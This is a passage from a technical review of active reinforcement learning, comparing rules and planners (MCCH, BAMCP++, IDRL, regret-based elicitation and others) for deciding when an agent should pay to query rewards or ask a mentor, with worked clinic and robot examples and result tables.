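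After four cures in ten patients, the gap is 0.091, so m̂ = 2 × (11 × 0.091)² = 2, and c × m̂ is 1 point. Perfect information about the new drug would be worth about 0.024 points per patient, so with 10,000 patients to come, R̂ is about 240. With α = 1, the clinic keeps asking. After 41 cures in 100 patients, the gap is almost the same, but m̂ has risen to 162. That makes c × m̂ 81 points, while R̂ has fallen below 10, so the clinic stops asking.

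The heuristic avoids the one-step mistake because it compares the points lost over a whole run of queries with everything the agent might gain, but both sides favour asking. The left side includes only the queries needed to make the two actions look equal, and the right side is the gain if the agent then knew which action was better. With only 100 patients left, a clinic with four cures in ten and α = 1 would still query, even though ten more results would lose about 6 points and gain less than 1. A smaller α would correct for this, but the designer has to choose it.

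Schulze and Evans adapt the heuristic to problems with several states. Their agent queries if

c × μ < E × (Q_max − V)

Here E is the number of episodes remaining, V is the value of the best policy the agent currently knows, and Q_max is the value of the best policy that could still exist given the evidence. The number of queries needed to change the agent's mind is hard to estimate in this setting, so Schulze and Evans replace it with a constant μ that the designer tunes. They suggest using the highest total reward possible in an episode as an upper bound on Q_max.

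That limit can be very loose. Suppose a robot in a Late Fork with two forced moves knows that the forced moves earn nothing and that the right turn always earns 1 point, the most any move can earn. It has nothing left to learn, but the limit on Q_max is still 3, while V is only 1. With c = 0.5 and μ = 10, the robot would keep querying until only two walks remained. Until then, it would also waste queries on the forced moves, as it would under the fixed-quota rule.

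### How the stopping rules performed

Krueger and colleagues tested MCCH on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and a horizon of 10,000 steps, at query costs of 2 and 50. A single query at the higher cost loses as much as 50 successes earn. Every method chose its actions with a standard bandit algorithm called DMED, and they differed only in when they queried. The alternatives were:

- A knowledge gradient that looks several queries ahead. Krueger and colleagues knew of no efficient way to calculate it for rewards of 0 or 1, so they approximated the beliefs and rewards with normal distributions.
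- Querying at step t with probability 1/t. This makes about ten queries over 10,000 steps, whatever they cost.
- Querying until DMED has narrowed its choice to a single action.

MCCH never quite beat the best of the other rules, but it performed more reliably across the two query costs. The last two rules sometimes did poorly because they don't depend on the query cost, c.

In a second experiment, Krueger and colleagues compared MCCH with a rule that stops querying at a step fixed in advance. They set c = 2 and used six actions, one with a success rate of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4. MCCH had slightly lower average regret, and its results were much less sensitive to α than the fixed rule's results were to its stopping time. This is probably the best argument for MCCH, since a designer who doesn't know the success rates can't tune a stopping time to them.

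Tucker and colleagues later compared MCCH with three rules of their own:

- Fixed-N makes a number of queries set in advance by a version of the (n/2c)^(2/3) formula.
- Worth-it-Width stops when the agent is confident which action is best, or when the remaining difference is too small to be worth resolving.
- Delta Max Regret queries if an answer would lower an upper limit on future regret by more than c.

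The experiments used two actions, c = 1 and horizons of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Fixed-N gave steady results but didn't adapt to the size of the gap. MCCH stopped earlier than the adaptive rules and was much more likely to commit to the wrong action. These mistakes did little harm when the gap was small or the horizon short, but Delta Max Regret did better when either was larger. So MCCH can also stop too early, even though it looks more than one query ahead.

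Delta Max Regret can also decide case by case whether to ask. Tucker and colleagues tested it on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent chose which article to show each visitor and could check whether the choice was good, with a penalty for each check. Delta Max Regret did as well as a regression model trained on all the data without penalty, while Fixed-N asked more often than necessary.

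### When a mistake is permanent

In all of these bandits, the agent can recover from a bad action by choosing a better one at the next step. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study problems in which some mistakes are permanent. In their simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell on its own which is which. Asking to see the reward afterwards would be useless. Before acting, their agent can instead ask a mentor what the mentor would do in its place.

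At each step, the agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. If its current state is too far from every state in which it asked and the mentor took that action, it asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random with a small probability, to keep improving its predictions.

Plaut and colleagues prove limits on both the number of queries and the regret, measured against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If D numbers describe each state, then over n steps and up to constant factors,

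expected queries ≤ n^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) × (v + 1/σ + spread)

regret ≤ L × n^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) × (v × log n + 1/σ)

Here v measures how varied the mentor's possible policies are, and σ is larger when the states the agent visits are less concentrated in a few places. The spread is the average of the greatest distance between any two visited states, raised to the power D. L measures how quickly advice from one state becomes unreliable in another.

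Both limits grow more slowly than n, so the share of steps on which the agent asks falls toward zero as the horizon gets longer. Unlike the clinic, this agent never permanently stops asking, because an unfamiliar state can appear at any time and the probability of a random query stays the same throughout a run. The agent also doesn't weigh a query cost against reward, since Plaut and colleagues treat queries and regret as separate quantities to keep low.

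The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Advice carries over between nearby states, so the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar one.
- The agent can measure the distance between states perfectly.
- The agent observes the state fully and knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's. This set has to be simple enough for v to be finite.
- The states are not too concentrated, so that σ is above zero. A version of the result without this assumption needs a stricter measure of v.

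The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and the agent never needs to see a reward. But the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so if the mentor is mediocre, the agent may be too.

The limit on queries depends heavily on the number of dimensions, D. With one dimension, the power of n is 3/4, which gives about 32,000 queries over a million steps, or 3% of steps, ignoring the other factors. With ten dimensions, the power is 21/22, which gives queries on about 53% of steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are "only barely sublinear" when D is large, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent recorded data at the start could reduce the number of queries considerably, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space of states by asking.

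## Does planning over future beliefs beat simple querying rules?

An agent with a transition model can work out which rewards could change its choices, but it may still never ask about any of them. Two standard ways of exploring with a model have this problem: optimism and posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling). Schulze and Evans point out that agents using either method plan as if they knew which possible world they were in, so they have no reason to query.

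Suppose the clinic in the drug trial has six patients left. The old drug cures half of its patients, the clinic has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief about the new one, and each query subtracts 0.5 points. The clinic uses posterior sampling and draws a world in which the new drug cures 90% of patients. In that world, the new drug earns 0.9 points per patient without a query and 0.4 with one, so the clinic prescribes it without checking the result. The clinic can sample another world for the next patient, but its belief about the new drug is the same as before.

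Sampling more worlds doesn't help if the clinic solves each one separately. If it knew the cure rate and always prescribed the better drug, it would expect 3.95 points from the six patients, averaged over its belief. One query would lower this to 3.45, because it loses 0.5 points in every world and doesn't change which drug the clinic prescribes. The 3.95 average is also too high, since the clinic doesn't know the cure rate.

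The clinic needs a single plan that it can follow without knowing which world it is in. It could give the first patient the new drug, spend 0.5 points to see the result, and keep using the drug only if the patient recovers. The first patient earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points on average and the other five earn 0.625 each, for a total of 3.125. Without a query, the clinic can expect only 3. The query is worthwhile because the later prescriptions depend on the answer.

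### A state that includes the belief

An agent can plan over its future beliefs by treating its belief as part of the state, which turns the problem into a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) defines this process by pairing each ordinary state with the history of the agent's actions and observations, which determines its belief. The agent doesn't know how the world works, but it can calculate the probability of each observation under its current belief and how that observation would change the belief. The enlarged problem is therefore fully known, and in principle the agent can solve it with ordinary planning.

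Guez and colleagues' agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transitions. Schulze and Evans add uncertainty about the rewards and give each action a version with a query and a version without. If n steps remain, the value of being in state s with belief b is

Vₙ(s, b) = max over a and i of { E[r] − i × c + E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, b′)] }

with V₀ = 0. Here i is 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it doesn't, and b′ is its belief after the step. The agent always updates this belief on the new state s′, but updates it on the reward only if it has queried.

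A query subtracts c immediately and can add value only through the last term. On a forced move in a Late Fork with unrelated rewards, no answer changes the agent's later choices, so querying is worse than not querying by exactly c. The formula also accounts for answers that are valuable only together. The clinic whose old drug cures 80% gains nothing from one result with the new drug but can gain from two. A plan that starts with one query includes the option of a second, so the clinic can see that the first is worth making.

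The same construction can help train language models. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses it to decide how many attempts a model should make at each training question. The planner represents its belief about the model's chance of solving each question as a Beta distribution, so its state is two numbers per question.

Most problems need a much larger state, and each query adds branches to the tree of possible futures. Suppose the clinic knows neither drug's cure rate. A prescription without a query has one observable outcome, while one with a query has two, cure or failure. Two drugs therefore give six branches per patient and about 3.7 quadrillion possible histories for 20 patients. The planner can merge the many histories that end with the same counts of cures and failures, but merging provides only limited help in larger problems. *Reflect-then-Plan*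 (2025) notes that the computation needed to solve a Bayes-adaptive process grows quickly with the number of states and actions.

### How BAMCP searches the tree

Guez and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), examines only a sample of these futures. Before each real action, it runs many simulations, each with the following steps:

1. Draw one possible world from the agent's current belief.
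2. Move down the tree from the present situation. At each point, choose the action with the highest value of Q + u × √(log N / Nₐ), where Q is the average return so far for that action, N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, and Nₐ is the number that then took the action. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and u sets how strongly. The sampled world determines what happens next.
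3. On reaching a situation that isn't in the tree, add it.
4. Finish the simulation with a rollout, in which a simple policy picks the remaining actions. BAMCP trains this policy by Q-learning on the agent's real experience.
5. Use the total reward to update the average for every action taken inside the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree, observes what happens, and searches again.

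Each simulation uses a single sampled world, as in posterior sampling, but the simulated agent doesn't know which world it is in and chooses its actions inside the tree only from what it has observed so far. Suppose 1,000 simulations start by giving a patient the new drug and querying the result. About 500 of them produce a cure, mostly in worlds where the drug works well. The average cure rate across the worlds in those 500 simulations is about 0.75, which is also the clinic's estimate after seeing one cure. The simulations that reach a branch therefore already reflect the right belief for it, so the algorithm doesn't have to update beliefs during the search. It can also save time by sampling only the parts of a world that a simulation visits.

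Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's estimates approach the ideal ones, to within a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows. BAMCP averaged 965 points in a maze where it had 1.5 seconds to plan each step, while the best of the other algorithms they ran averaged 671. They also cite a score of 818 for Dearden and colleagues' Bayesian Q-learning, but give no planning time for it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adapts BAMCP to tasks defined by logical rules. The adapted version ends a simulation early if the agent has broken a rule and can no longer complete the task.

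### Why simulated answers look worthless

BAMCP needs only small changes to handle queries. Schulze and Evans include each action in the tree both with and without a query, create separate branches for different rewards only after a query, and leave queries out of the rollouts because the answers would not be used there. The algorithm still approaches the ideal policy as the number of simulations grows, but in practice it queries far too rarely.

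They describe the cause as a vicious circle. The rollout policy learns only from rewards that the agent has actually queried. The agent queries only if its simulations yield more reward after a query, which happens only if the simulated agent uses the answer. An untrained rollout policy doesn't use it. Even if one action has been rewarded ten times out of ten earlier in a simulation, the policy is just as likely to choose the other one.

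Suppose the simulated clinic with six patients pays for the first result and then picks drugs at random for the other five. Each of those five adds an expected 0.5 points whatever the result was, so the expected total is 2.5 after the query cost. Picking at random without ever asking has an expected total of 3. The simulations therefore make a good query look half a point worse than not asking.

If the simulated clinic instead picks the drug that looks better with probability p, the answer is worth 0.125 × (2p − 1) points for each later patient. With five patients left after the test, the query is worth making only if p is above 0.9. With 20 left, p only has to be above 0.6. Short horizons are therefore hard for this kind of planner, because the query looks worthwhile only if the simulated clinic almost always picks the drug that looks better.

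Random variation in the simulations makes the problem worse. The query in this example gains only 0.125 points overall, but a single simulation of the five later patients can produce anything from zero to five cures. A few unlucky simulations can make querying look bad, and the search then rarely tries it again.

BAMCP can fail in this way even when the agent doesn't have to query for rewards. Schulze and Evans tested it on Double-Loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent knows the rewards but not the transitions. The best policy goes all the way around one of two loops. BAMCP did very well with loops of length 4, but its performance fell quickly as the loops got longer, until it was no better than a simple Q-learner. Reaching the far end of the better loop is worthwhile only if the agent then goes around it many times, and most of BAMCP's simulations don't include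 those repeated trips.

### The two repairs in BAMCP++

Schulze and Evans's improved planner, BAMCP++, makes two changes.

The first is delayed tree expansion, in which BAMCP++ runs several rollouts from each new situation the search reaches before it starts comparing individual actions. This makes the early estimates less noisy, so the search is less likely to discard a query because of a few bad simulations.

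The second is a rollout policy that learns during the simulation. BAMCP++ starts each simulation with a copy of the Q-learner trained on real experience. If the simulated agent queries a reward, the copy updates its Q-values and uses them for the rest of the simulation, which spans repeated episodes. A simulated clinic that pays to learn a patient's outcome and sees a cure is then more likely to prescribe the same drug to later patients, so simulations with a useful query begin to yield more reward than those without one.

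These rollouts take longer to run and depend on a model-free learner. The learner can't work out the value of a question on its own, but it can use an answer well enough once the planner has obtained one. Schulze and Evans compare this setup to AlphaZero, the game-playing program in which a fast neural network guides a slower search.

### Tests on small problems

Schulze and Evans first compared BAMCP and BAMCP++ on a choice between two actions with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Both planners began with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief about each action, had a query cost of 0.5, and used 200,000 simulations. The main comparison used horizons of up to 40 steps, with 100 runs at each horizon.

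An agent that knew the better action would earn 32 points on average over 40 steps without asking, or 30.5 after losing points for three queries. BAMCP++ usually came close to the benchmark with up to three queries, while BAMCP performed more like an agent choosing at random. BAMCP used the answers it got, but it almost never queried over 30 steps and rarely did over 50, although the ideal agent would certainly query on the first few steps.

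BAMCP++ was near-optimal for horizons longer than 15 steps but did worse on shorter ones, even at 12 steps, where the ideal agent would still query. With a horizon of 15, it needed more than 100,000 simulations before querying on the first step looked better than not querying. The two success rates are far apart, so even a single answer will usually indicate the right action, and the problem is easy once the agent decides to ask.

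BAMCP++ was also the planner that queried only at the fork in the earlier Late Fork test with two forced moves. It did so without being given a rule about forced moves, and it earned close to the maximum when it had more than 17 episodes.

### The comparison with simple rules

Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners, one using the fixed-quota rule to query and the other using the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH). The test included 25 random environments with five states and three actions, and larger versions of the two forks. The query cost was 0.5 throughout. These are the average returns, with standard deviations in parentheses.

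| Environment | Horizon | BAMCP++ | Fixed quota | MCCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 100 steps | 60.2 (8.8) | 55.7 (16) | 48.5 (17) |
| Late Fork, size 4 | 30 episodes | 28.2 (0.7) | 26.1 (2.9) | 25.1 (9.0) |
| Late Fork, size 5 | 30 episodes | 27.4 (0.2) | 25.6 (2.5) | 25.7 (8.2) |
| Late Fork, size 4 | 50 episodes | 45.2 (0.7) | 46.3 (7.6) | 41.7 (12) |
| Late Fork, size 5 | 50 episodes | 43.5 (1.0) | 45.2 (5.3) | 42.1 (13) |
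| Early Fork, size 4 | 30 episodes | 25.9 (1.9) | 24.5 (2.5) | 22.8 (11) |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 30 episodes | 23.8 (3.7) | 23.7 (2.5) | 22.8 (10) |
| Early Fork, size 4 | 50 episodes | 41.2 (3.2) | 43.2 (8.8) | 40.1 (17) |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 50 episodes | 32.9 (6.9) | 42.9 (5.5) | 39.3 (16) |

BAMCP++ did best on the random environments and on every fork with 30 episodes, although its lead on the larger Early Fork was only 0.1 points. With 50 episodes, the fixed quota did best on every fork. On the larger Early Fork, it beat MCCH by 3.6 points and BAMCP++ by 10.

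An agent can earn at most 1 point per episode on the forks, for a maximum total of 30 or 50 points. Subtracting each agent's average return from that maximum gives the points it lost, including query costs.

| Environment | BAMCP++, 30 episodes | BAMCP++, 50 episodes | Fixed quota, 30 episodes | Fixed quota, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork, size 4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Late Fork, size 5 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
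| Early Fork, size 4 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

The quota's losses hardly change with the horizon, because it makes its queries early and then stops. BAMCP++'s losses more than double when the horizon increases from 30 to 50 episodes.

Schulze and Evans attribute this mainly to the fixed number of simulations. The larger Early Fork with 50 episodes takes 250 steps, and its tree of possible futures is far larger than that of the smaller Late Fork with 30 episodes. BAMCP++ still ran only 200,000 simulations before each step, so it was less likely to find the best way to explore. At its average rate of loss over 30 episodes, it would have lost about 10 points over 50, but it lost 17. The longer horizon therefore seems to have made the search worse. An ideal planner would benefit from a longer horizon because it would have more time to use each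 answer.

The rewards also suited a quota because they were all 0 or 1, which limits their noise, and the best actions were rarely almost tied. A quota that worked on the random environments was therefore likely to work on the forks too. The chosen quota was probably a single query per move, because a quota of two would have lost 4 points on the smaller Late Fork's four forced moves alone, more than the learner's average total loss. One query per move was apparently enough to find a good route most of the time, so smarter querying could not have reduced the loss much further.

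### What the comparison leaves open

The result on the random environments is the best evidence that planning over future beliefs can beat a simple rule, but several things differed besides the query rule.

BAMCP++ used a model to choose both its moves and its queries, while the quota agent was a Q-learner. The planner could have won because it asked better questions, because it learned faster from the same answers, or both. Schulze and Evans report that BAMCP++ earned more without querying more, which they take as a sign that it chose better where to explore and what to query. They would have needed a model-based agent with a fixed quota to separate these explanations.

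Krueger and colleagues' experiments come closer to such a test, because their agents all chose moves by posterior sampling but queried differently. Their simulated query rollouts also avoid the vicious circle, because each simulation includes the agent's later learning. But no querying rule did best in every environment.

BAMCP++ also had an advantage on the random environments because its initial belief was the exact distribution from which Schulze and Evans had drawn them. They used the same belief on the forks, where it was a poorer match, and this may have contributed to the planner's losses there. An engineer with a real problem would rarely know the right distribution.

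Schulze and Evans also tuned the methods differently. They tuned BAMCP++ and the fixed quota on the random environments and then kept those settings. MCCH did so badly under this procedure that they tuned it separately for each kind of environment. Even with this advantage, it finished behind BAMCP++ in every comparison except the larger Early Fork with 50 episodes, which is fairly strong evidence against this version of the heuristic.

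The size of the planner's lead is uncertain. If the standard deviations for the random environments describe differences between the 25 environments, the 4.5-point lead is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.7. Comparing the agents environment by environment could give a clearer answer, but the published averages aren't enough to do this. The planner also needed far more computation. On the larger Early Fork with 50 episodes, it ran 50 million simulations per run and lost to a learner that needs almost none.

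### Sophisticated Learning

Later planners also simulate their own learning. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) builds on active inference, a framework in which an agent values information as well as reward. It starts from Sophisticated Inference, a planner that searches over sequences of actions and predicts how future observations would change its belief about the current state.

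Sophisticated Learning adds three things to this search:

- It updates the agent's beliefs about how the world works within each simulated future.
- It gives extra credit to actions that should change those beliefs.
- It uses later observations to reinterpret earlier ones, which Hodson and colleagues call backward smoothing.

The planner's test environment is a 10 × 10 grid where an agent has to find food, water and a place to sleep. Their locations depend on a season that the agent can't see, and the season has a 5% chance of changing at each step. The agent can learn the season by visiting a hill, but the hill doesn't show where anything is. The agent dies if it goes too long without a resource, with limits of 22 steps for food, 20 for water and 25 for sleep. A visit to the hill is a query about the state, and it uses up some of the agent's limited time.

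Suppose the agent finds food without knowing the season. If it then visits the hill, it can work out which season it was probably in when it found the food, and return to that spot when that season comes around again. Sophisticated Learning often did this. Sophisticated Inference tended to keep exploring instead, because its simulations didn't include how its knowledge would improve later.

Hodson and colleagues also tested a Bayes-adaptive planner, with and without a bonus for rarely visited places. All four planners looked nine steps ahead and could carry what they learned from one life to the next. These are their average survival times, in steps, estimated from up to 2,000 runs.

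| Planner | Life 20 | Life 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated Inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive planner | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive planner with bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |

By the 40th life, Sophisticated Learning survived 8% longer than Sophisticated Inference and 35% longer than the Bayes-adaptive planner. An agent that found nothing would live for about 20 steps, and Sophisticated Learning survived about twice as many steps beyond that as the Bayes-adaptive planner did.

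The Bayes-adaptive planner also updates its beliefs during its search, so this isn't a comparison between planning over beliefs and not doing so. The planner probably failed for much the same reason as BAMCP. Without backward smoothing, its simulations didn't include the main benefit of visiting the hill, which is to connect the food it has already found with a season. Most of that benefit also comes more than nine steps later. Hodson and colleagues didn't test the three additions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

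Rewarding information for its own sake can help a planner that can't look far enough ahead to see how it will use the information. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to add such rewards to a Bayes-adaptive process. But these rewards can distract the agent. When Hodson and colleagues gave the agents full knowledge of the grid, the Bayes-adaptive planner survived longer than Sophisticated Inference, probably because Sophisticated Inference visited the hill too often.

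The advantage of Sophisticated Learning was smaller in other layouts. Across 15 random arrangements of the grid, it survived 26.2 steps in the 40th life, against 25.0 for Sophisticated Inference. By the 110th life, both survived about 29. Neither had learned very much by then, considering that an agent can live for 20 steps without finding anything. Sophisticated Learning sometimes became confident early on that a resource was in the wrong place, then kept returning there and dying before it could correct the mistake.

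### Searching fewer branches

The results on the forks suggest that a planner needs to allocate its simulations more carefully. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) proposes a way to do this for problems where the agent sees the state only through noisy observations. Like Schulze and Evans, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg give each action two versions. One creates a separate branch for every possible observation, while the other ignores the observation and continues along a single branch.

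Laouar and colleagues' planner, VOIMCP, reduces the score of the observing version by a fraction κ of its estimated value. If κ is 0.1 and a plan that uses observations is worth 10 points, the search favors ignoring them unless doing so would lose more than 1 point. This penalty affects only the search and isn't a real query cost. They prove that the possible loss from ignoring observations grows in proportion to κ.

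VOIMCP was tested on tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and tagging a moving target with a robot that could receive about 1.5 million different observations. With 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, it earned more reward on average than all three alternatives in every task. It searched deeper than the planners that always branched on observations because it created fewer branches. A planner that favoured observations with high uncertainty did worst in all three tasks, which supports using the value of information rather than uncertainty alone.

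Laouar and colleagues warn that VOIMCP may keep ignoring valuable observations if its search fails to discover their value. BAMCP's failure to query was a similar problem. VOIMCP may also help less in active reinforcement learning, where a move without a query already has no branches for different rewards.

Another approach is to replace the rollouts with a neural network. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) describes a planner that stores a compact, learned summary of the agent's belief at each point in the tree. The network estimates the value of a new point from this summary. It could in principle learn that a better-informed belief is worth more, which BAMCP's rollouts don't capture. To learn this for queries that carry a penalty, though, it would need training examples in which an agent asks a question and then makes good use of the answer.

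## Which rewards need asking about in larger problems?

Searching over future beliefs was too slow on forks only five moves long, so it is infeasible for problems with thousands of states. An agent can use less computation by finding the few rewards that determine which policy is best, asking about those, and planning once it has the answers. It then doesn't have to plan each question together with everything that might follow from it.

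Most of the methods in this section also relax the rules of active reinforcement learning. The agent can ask about any state it has data on without visiting it first, and it tries to learn a good policy with as few queries as possible instead of weighing each one against c.

### Asking about the reward behind the worst case

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that has a transition model but knows only a lower and an upper bound for each reward. It asks a person yes-or-no questions of the form "does this move earn at least b points?", and each answer tightens one bound. They chose this kind of question because people find it very hard to put exact numbers on their preferences.

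The agent judges a policy by the most it could lose by following it:

maximum regret of π = max over r and π′ of [return of π′ under r − return of π under r]

Here r is any set of rewards within the bounds and π′ is any rival policy. The agent follows the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the corridor robot knows that the left turn earns between 1 and 4 points and the right turn between 3 and 6. If it turns right, it could lose at most 1 point compared with turning left, because right could earn 3 and left 4. If it turns left, it could lose 5. It therefore plans to turn right and asks whether that turn earns at least 4.5. If the answer is yes, turning right earns more than turning left possibly could, and the robot can stop asking without knowing either reward exactly.

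The calculation also identifies the rival policy that would do best in the worst case. For each move, the agent multiplies the gap between the bounds by the expected visits under its own policy or the rival, whichever is larger. It asks about the move with the largest product and sets b at the midpoint between the bounds, so either answer halves the gap.

This rule ignores moves that neither policy makes, but not moves that both make equally often. If each of the corridor's two forced moves could earn anything from 0 to 10 points, the robot would ask four questions about them before its first question about a turn. None of the four answers could reduce its maximum regret, because rewards for forced moves cancel when the robot compares policies. Multiplying the gap by the difference in how often the two policies make the move would avoid these questions.

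Regan and Boutilier tested the rule on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, which gave 50 unknown rewards. On average, the agent found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 queries and could prove that its policy was optimal in fewer than 100. It asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few. At the end, the total width of the gaps was still 67.8% of the original. Another rule, which always asked about the widest gap, cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

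In a larger test, a program divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. There were 900 combinations of state and action, and each answer required a server to run a demanding simulation. Regret fell almost to zero after about 200 queries, which covered only 12% of the combinations. It helped that a server never becomes less useful when it gets more resources, because the program could then use one answer to tighten several bounds.

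An agent that does lose points for each query could use maximum regret to decide when to stop asking. If it can lose at most 0.01 points per episode and has 40 episodes left, further information can be worth at most 0.4 points. If each query takes away c = 0.5 points, it should ask nothing more. This limit holds only if the answers are reliable, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

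### Comparing policies that might be best

An agent that keeps only bounds can't take into account that some rewards within them are much more likely than others. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, use a probability distribution over rewards instead. Their method, IDRL, first uses repeated posterior sampling to collect a set of policies that might be best. It then chooses a query in two steps:

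π₁, π₂ = the pair of policies with the largest H[G(π) − G(π′)]

q* = the query with the largest I[G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q]

G(π) is the expected return of π according to the agent's belief about the rewards. H measures how uncertain the agent is about a quantity, and I is the amount by which it expects an answer to reduce that uncertainty. The agent finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce that uncertainty most. If its beliefs follow normal distributions, it can use variances for both steps.

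Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and can ask them to rate each item. The robot has four moves, and only two policies might be best. Both collect a cherry and neither collects a pear, so the robot needs only two queries instead of four, one about an apple and one about some corn.

Suppose one policy collects the apple and the other the corn, and the robot's beliefs about the four ratings are independent. The variances are 9 for the cherry, 9 for the pear, 4 for the corn and 1 for the apple. The difference between the two returns then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. An exact rating of the corn would reduce this variance by 4, a rating of the apple would reduce it by 1, and a rating of the cherry or the pear would not reduce it at all, so IDRL asks about the corn first. A method that tries to learn all the ratings would start with the cherry or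 the pear.

The agent could instead try to reduce its uncertainty about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues argue against this because tracking a belief over all possible policies is intractable, and because learning which of two nearly equal policies is better helps the agent very little.

IDRL still measures uncertainty rather than decision value, so it can choose the wrong pair of policies. Suppose policy A is ahead of B by 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, and ahead of C by 1 point with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between A and B is more uncertain, but an answer about it would almost never change the agent's choice. This mistake is rare because B would beat A in fewer than one in 2,000 draws, so it would seldom be in the set of policies IDRL collects.

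The clearest results come from two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a passage and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The table shows how far the policies learned after 20 queries fell short of one trained on the true rewards.

| How the agent chose clips | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most uncertain rating | 13.3 | 17.2 |
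| Largest expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing the most uncertain clips did slightly worse than choosing at random. IDRL began with clips near the start of the passage and moved further along as the robot's policy improved, while the other methods spread their queries over the whole passage. IDRL's policies were much better, even though its model of the rewards wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

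IDRL took about 40 hours on each robot to achieve these gains, compared with two or three hours for the other methods, because it had to keep computing new policies. The extra computation is worthwhile if the answers come from an expert whose time is expensive.

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In a simple driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing the most uncertain query. Lindner and colleagues tested a neural-network version on eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons between clips. It learned faster on average, but on a few tasks, such as making a simulated "half-cheetah" run, it did worse than choosing queries at random. Each task had only five runs, and IDRL drew its clips from a wider pool than the other methods, so query selection may not explain all of the difference.

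An agent that asks only about rewards that matter now may also be poorly prepared if its environment changes. If someone opened a path to the pear, the food robot would know nothing about the pear's rating. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn rewards that must carry over to other environments.

### Choosing labels for recorded data

IDRL can run each policy and count the visits, so it doesn't need a table of transitions, but it does need an environment or simulator where policies are easy to run. Chaudhari and colleagues remove this requirement by giving their learner only a fixed set of recorded moves. A selection strategy picks a limited number of states, and every recorded move from those states gets its true reward. The learner then runs Q-learning on the records, normally with zero for each missing reward. The strategy's score is the average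 return of the resulting policy.

In the smaller environments, the records came from an agent that followed an expert policy about half the time and otherwise acted at random. Chaudhari and colleagues compared three basic strategies:

- Visitation favours the states that appear most often in the records.
- Uniform picks states at random.
- Guided starts out like visitation, then shifts toward states that lead directly to the state with the highest current Q-value.

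They also tested versions of visitation and guided that use visits by the policy learned so far instead of the recorded visits. These are the average returns with rewards for half of the states. The second column gives the return from the best possible choice of states.

| Environment | Best choice | Visitation | Visitation, learned policy | Guided | Guided, learned policy | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
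| Graph | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Tree | 17.8 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 13.2 |
| Cliff walk | −75 | −166 | −87 | −133 | −89 | −1,236 |
| Two rooms | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Two rooms with traps | 1.0 | −23.3 | −20.1 | −16.4 | −15.4 | −13.3 |
| Frozen lake | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Random choice was the worst strategy in the first three environments and the best in the last three. The visitation strategy was generally useful when there were few labels. The guided strategy tended to improve as labels were added and the Q-values became more reliable.

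Chaudhari and colleagues explain the two-rooms case by saying that the frequency rule misses the narrow passage. That explanation is doubtful for the version without traps, where every reward is zero except the one at the goal. The learner already assumes zero for unlabelled states, so labelling the passage can't change what it learns.

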